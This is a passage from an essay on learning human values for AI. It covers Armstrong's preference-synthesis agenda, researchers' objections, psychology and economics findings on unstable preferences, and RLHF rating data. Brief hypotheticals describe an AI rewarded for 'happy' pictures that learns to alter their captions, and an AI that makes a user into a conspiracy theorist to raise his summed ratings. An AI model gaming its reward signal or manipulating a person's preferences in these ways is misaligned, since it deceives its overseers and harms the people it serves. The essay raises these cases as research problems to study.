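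Armstrong accepts that there are many choices like this, but he hopes they don't matter much, because each version should still avoid disaster. This is surely true for cake, and the choice is less stark if the person can eat part of the slice. Suppose their pleasure grows with the square root of the amount eaten, so that the first bites count most, while the harm to their health grows in proportion to the amount. The best amount is then 56% of the slice without the meta-preference, 36% if it multiplies health by 1.25, and 14% if it doubles it, and all of these are tolerable. The smoker may not have a middle option, since a few cigarettes a day can keep an addiction going. Two rules could then lead to very different lives, though neither would be a disaster of the kind Armstrong has in mind.

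His main argument that the procedure would avoid larger disasters is that it uses all of a person's preferences, including very general ones such as not killing everyone. If the AI extrapolated badly from someone's views on pain and autonomy, these general preferences would correct the error. He also argues that a smart AI should recognise any failure that we would clearly recognise, such as ending human relationships because they can be painful. These arguments are reassuring about an AI that can only approximate the procedure, but only if the procedure itself gives good results. When a reader asked how we could be confident of that, Armstrong pointed to the arguments in the agenda and said that more research was needed.

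His own rules can also conflict. He would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, which include everyone dying. Suppose that a hundred everyday preferences, each with weight 1, favour a plan that would kill everyone, and that the preference against killing everyone has weight 1,000. The plan loses badly, but if the rule for extreme situations divides that weight by 20, it falls to 50, and the plan wins by 100 to 50. Armstrong would add a slight penalty for ambiguous extreme outcomes, and he recommends checking the finished function against a few criteria from outside the procedure. Those checks would probably catch this plan. But safety then depends largely on the checks, so it isn't true that almost any rule would be safe without them.

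### Objections from other researchers

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, objected to the step that extends preferences to every possible world. He values positive conscious experiences, but he has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He didn't see how standard machine learning could settle such a hard philosophical question, and suggested that we first try to understand how people do philosophy so that we could teach it to an AI. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

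This reply only moves the problem to an earlier step. Armstrong grounds a word's meaning in the things that usually accompany what it refers to. In our experience, consciousness accompanies living bodies, faces and speech, but a machine that talks has only some of these. Dai has since urged philosophers to make such problems clearer to AI researchers, even when they can't solve them directly.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on the agenda that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only in a simplified model of them. Once someone has chosen the model and the procedure, he argued, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check itself against. Steiner found this liberating, because the task becomes modelling people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather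 than learning one.

Armstrong also offered a milder description, in which people lack consistent preferences and the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. This seems closer to his own procedure. If partial preferences exist in people's heads, a function that ignored most of them would be a bad summary, even if no single function is right. The cake example has no single correct answer, but an AI that concluded the person wanted neither cake nor health would be wrong.

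In a longer response, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner complained that too many parts of the plan were designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features, but eventually succeeded with much larger models that had almost no hand-designed features. He suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in eliciting partial preferences and reasoning about meta-preferences, since "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented". That is a serious problem if meta-preferences can decide the outcome. Armstrong conceded to another reader that, given the right data, methods that recognise pictures of cats might also learn to understand minds, but said that this would not settle underdefined preferences.

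Steiner did not think that prediction alone would be enough either. An AI that learns only to predict people may describe them at a much lower level than the concepts they think in. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but an AI that had learned this wish as a description of their organs would try to prevent it. A commenter answered that people learn the values of foreigners well enough, although no two brains work in the same way. Steiner replied that people who agree about everyday cases can still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones.

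John Wentworth raised a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagined an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but he doesn't notice it in the pictures. If he gives low ranks only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the AI may learn that he prefers genocides to go unreported, when in fact he wants there to be no genocide, whether or not he would ever hear of it.

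People care about the real world and not just their impression of it. But the things they care about, such as trees or other people's happiness, are variables in their own model of the world. Wentworth describes a person as maximising the expected value of a utility function over these variables, most of which the person can't observe. An AI that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, while one that uses a better model of its own may lack some of the variables. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Trees are easier because they form a pattern in the world that even an alien could recognise and use to make predictions.

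Armstrong's procedure offers a partial answer, which is to make the wish conditional, so that ghosts should be happy if they exist. Since they don't, the wish has no effect. That may be fine for ghosts, but someone might tend the family graves for the sake of their ancestors' spirits. On learning that there are no spirits, they might stop, or they might carry on out of love or respect, and the AI can't tell which from the fact that spirits don't exist. Another researcher commented that the right way to handle a concept that refers to nothing real depends on the preferences of the person who has it, so nobody should impose a general solution. This fits well with Armstrong's use of meta-preferences, although many people will never have thought about what they would want if one of their concepts failed in this way.

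### What became of the agenda

Armstrong worked through the procedure on paper in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where an imaginary robot has preferences about objects on a conveyor belt and about where they go on the floor. Some preferences have an average weight and a spread, to represent uncertainty about their strength. When a newcomer asked for open problems, he suggested making this model work better and more generally. Nobody appears to have published a system that builds a real person's utility function this way.

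His later work concentrates on what to do when a concept stops fitting the world. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, calls this "model splintering". For example, people once defined death as the heart stopping, and a police AI that still used that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

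By 2022 Armstrong was working on this at a company called Aligned AI. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, he said there is no "true essence of human value" to reach. Some concepts have one natural successor, as energy did after relativity, and others have several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. He thought values could extend well too, and his example was the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

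Armstrong described a test with pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". An AI rewarded for happy pictures has no need to separate the faces from the captions until it learns to change the captions. It should then produce both interpretations of its goal, one about faces and one about captions, and something else has to decide between them. He listed several ways of choosing, such as extending everyday values first and then fitting them to meta-preferences, or beginning with the meta-preferences. He said that nobody really knew which would work better, so the question raised by the cake was still open three years after the agenda.

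*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports success on a standard test of this kind. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the game's level, and ordinary agents keep running right when someone later moves it. The researchers' agent solved the challenge. This is useful progress, but the researchers already knew that the goal was the coin. In the cake example, designers have no known goal to test the AI against.

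Recent work has taken up Armstrong's concerns more than his procedure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites a paper by Armstrong and three colleagues calling for research on how preferences change. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also treats preferences as something people construct, but focuses on how they change over time. It wants designers to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences, so that the changes are free of manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. Armstrong's function covers only a short period. An assistant could serve a smoker perfectly by that function today, yet leave them wanting more cigarettes after five years of well-timed offers.

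## Whether people's preferences exist before they are asked

Armstrong keeps his one-step hypotheticals short so that the question has little influence on the answer. Psychologists have studied this influence for more than fifty years, and it can be large even when the question is very short.

### Bets and keyboards

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

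People first chose between the two bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people start from the amount they could win when they name a price, but focus more on the odds when they choose. They later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

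*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, reports the best-known experiment with social security numbers. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay for it. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers would pay $16. Later replications have often found smaller effects, so this effect may be unusually large.

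Yet nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. They seem to have known which product they preferred without knowing how much they wanted it. This is awkward for Armstrong's procedure, which depends on how strongly a person wants each thing.

### The ratings that train language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a language model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Position* whether these judgements are preferences at all.

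The researchers examined two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 when it was worded one way and 0 when it was worded another.

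The overall percentages are harder to interpret than these examples. The two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, so people may have noticed a real difference in the other 71. A much larger pool of PRISM pairs gives a rate of about 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involve requests that the researchers think deserve different scores. On the three pairs of requests they judged equivalent, 70.8% of people's ratings were consistent, and 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

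Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same reply from the same model. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", or answers from someone with no real opinion, and 14 to be constructed preferences, which form when a question or choice arises. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about.

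In the paper's most worrying result, removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. But raters count as more inconsistent the more their scores vary among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to a random selection of prompts they rated. A careful rater who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others dangerous would also show a lot of variation. In simulated panels of five, using only the consistent raters flipped 17 verdicts and using only the inconsistent ones flipped 11, so some of the flips probably come from changing who is on the panel. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but weaker evidence that the removed raters had no preferences.

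One person's instability is easy to confuse with disagreement between people. Suppose Ann always scores a reply 90 and Ben always scores it 20. The average is 55, and a company might reasonably respond by giving them different assistants. If Cara scores the same reply 90 on Monday and 20 on Thursday, the average is also 55, but an assistant for Cara would have nothing stable to learn from these scores. If each person rates each reply only once, the data can't separate the two cases. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget, which seems cheap. However, Ann and Ben may agree about what is good but take "helpful" to mean different things, and repeating items would not reveal this.

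### The rational agent inside

Economists have the same difficulty when they try to measure how well off people are. Behavioural welfare economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, good information and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

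They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when someone pays more than they need to for the same electricity. Their harder case is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and could sell it back, and their median valuation was $7.12. Others could choose between a mug and money, and their median was $3.12. Both groups were choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, so it seems irrational for their valuations to differ so much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

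Psychologists can explain such choices by what people pay attention to, and calling one pattern of attention correct doesn't improve the explanation. The economists who call these choices mistakes don't say what correct reasoning is or how it would produce a consistent ranking. Correct reasoning may sometimes leave two options unranked, so that someone can choose differently on different days without making a mistake.

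Replying to criticism of his work, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that we can identify a person's preferences without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe takes cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently and fruit when it doesn't. Hausman thinks that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Joe could confirm or dispute this. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias.

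Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), points out that choosing between two bets and pricing them give different answers, though neither method is obviously biased. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he may also value small pleasures and think it is possible to be too strict with oneself. In the cafeteria, he might equally have regretted having to eat fruit because he had brought too little money. If we ask Joe which of these moments shows his true self, his answer may depend on where he is at the time.

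The reply works well for Joe, whose judgement changes with his surroundings, but is less convincing for a smoker who wants to stop even while lighting up. If the smoker makes the same judgement in the shop, at home and halfway through a cigarette, there is much better reason to treat that judgement as their own and the smoking as a failure to act on it.

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), Fumagalli argues for a more modest position. Informed preferences are those a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and they need not be perfectly informed or consistent. Fumagalli argues that economists can identify them without assuming anything about an inner agent. One method, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when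 the first is available. If the choice varies with irrelevant features, such as how the options are displayed, the method does not rank the options unless the person misunderstood them.

Suppose a person values a mug at $3.12 or $7.12 depending on how we ask. The method still implies that they prefer the mug to $2 and $8 to the mug, but it doesn't rank the mug against amounts between the two valuations. Fumagalli thinks that people's choices are rarely so inconsistent that nothing useful remains, and cites experiments in which people were willing to correct circular choices. But Joe could become consistent by always eating cake or by always eating fruit, so consistency alone doesn't show which he prefers. The method avoids assuming an inner rational agent by giving no answer in the cases where economists most wanted one.

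### Values as learned influences

Shard theory tries to explain why a person's wants depend so much on the situation. Its main statement is *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), by the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it formed.

Their main example is a baby who happens to taste some juice. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever mental activity led to the taste, such as the impulse to reach for a cup. After many repetitions the baby reaches for juice whenever it is in sight, and later learns to plan ways of getting it. This learned influence on the baby's behavior remains strongest when juice is nearby or in mind. An adult has many such influences, which conflict or combine to shape what the person does next.

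On this account, coffee or the end of dinner may activate an influence toward smoking in a smoker, and a steep flight of stairs may activate one toward stopping. Both are real, and in principle somebody could discover them by studying the brain. But the smoker may have no overall ranking of smoking and stopping. An AI that learned all the influences perfectly would still need a way to decide between them.

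In one experiment, office workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they made the choice in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. This result is consistent with shard theory, but ordinary accounts of hunger and attention also explain it.

Shard theory is more speculative about where values come from. It assumes that genes supply fairly simple reward circuits and that people learn most of their values from experience. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that twin studies find many values substantially heritable. This doesn't refute the theory, since genes could influence values by changing what each person finds rewarding, but it does make an explanation based mainly on experience less complete.

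Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, raises a similar doubt. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), he describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy, and asks how it can behave coherently. In an earlier paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), he argues that the usual concept of a preference is inadequate for AI that learns values, and proposes defining values as mental representations with emotional associations that vary with context.

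### When the assistant changes the want

If experience forms people's wants, an AI system that someone uses every day will help form theirs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when designers ignore this. Russell co-wrote the paper, so it partly examines his own approach. It extends the usual mathematical model of decisions by letting the AI's actions change the person's reward function as well as the world.

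In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them and rates seeing one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If he stops seeing them, his original preferences return.

Suppose the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time have a similar incentive. Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the AI can then ignore his initial objection completely. Judging everything by his initial preferences protects him here, but if he began as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one even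 if he later changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such definitions of alignment and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. The most cautious one allows only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as the AI doing nothing, so in Bob's case the AI does nothing.

Most readers will think Bob's original preferences should count for more. But the paper notes that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. For instance, Bob might be afraid of water and hate his first swimming lesson, then love swimming for as long as he keeps it up. Many people would now side with the later Bob. So even complete knowledge of how a person's preferences respond to every action would not show which preferences an AI should serve. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem similarly implies that complete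 knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough, but in this case the designers already know every reward function the person could have.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints. The AI should not increase conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper commitments, and the person should endorse the outcome afterwards. It should not shift their preferences too far or too quickly, or worsen factual errors behind those preferences. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

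Neither constraint is enough on its own. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what the AI had done to him, so requiring his endorsement would not protect him. The limit on influence would protect him if designers set it tightly enough, because it compares his preferences with what they would have become under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. But the same limit might stop an AI from helping a smoker whose addiction would otherwise continue. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such a baseline is inadequate for addiction, and that designers need further normative commitments to say which changes are improvements. Their framework makes these commitments easier to see.

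### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for general-purpose AI. Some of their objections are mathematical. The usual reward function adds up scores for separate moments, so it cannot easily represent a wish to keep a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier. A utility function over whole histories can represent this wish, but it can also fit any behaviour.

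Utility functions also rank every pair of options, but people sometimes can't. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may think that neither option is better, but also that they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one option should make the person prefer it, and for many people it would not.

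The deeper objection is that preferences contain too little information, because they show how a person ranks options but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as health, honesty or beauty, so an AI that learns only the rankings will lack the information to extend them to new cases. They suggest modelling a decision in stages: a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs these judgements together where possible, and then acts. In such a model, Joe can weigh health against pleasure differently in the cafeteria and at the mirror.

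They also suggest that an AI might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that people make sensible use of their limited time and brainpower. This is another normative assumption, and it doesn't obviously settle whether smoking after dinner is a sensible habit or an addiction.

Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A reward function may be good enough for buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price. A general assistant should instead follow an ideal of what a good assistant does, including when the person's preferences are incomplete or have changed. In the smoker's case, people might agree, for example, that an assistant should respect a request to stop buying cigarettes but wait a day before acting on a request to start again. The assistant could follow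 this rule without deciding which request expressed what the smoker truly wanted.

One reply is that people need some idea of what they want before they can negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which also favours norms that people could agree on, treats mutual benefit as the aim of such agreements and defines it in terms of people's preferences or welfare. A norm can therefore settle a particular case without establishing what the person prefers, but judging whether the norm is good requires considering people's preferences. Rough preferences are often enough for this, as when people agree on a speed limit without knowing exactly how much they value a faster journey. The one-day wait for cigarettes is harder because people must weigh their freedom now against their resolutions, and they may answer differently after dinner than after a coughing fit.
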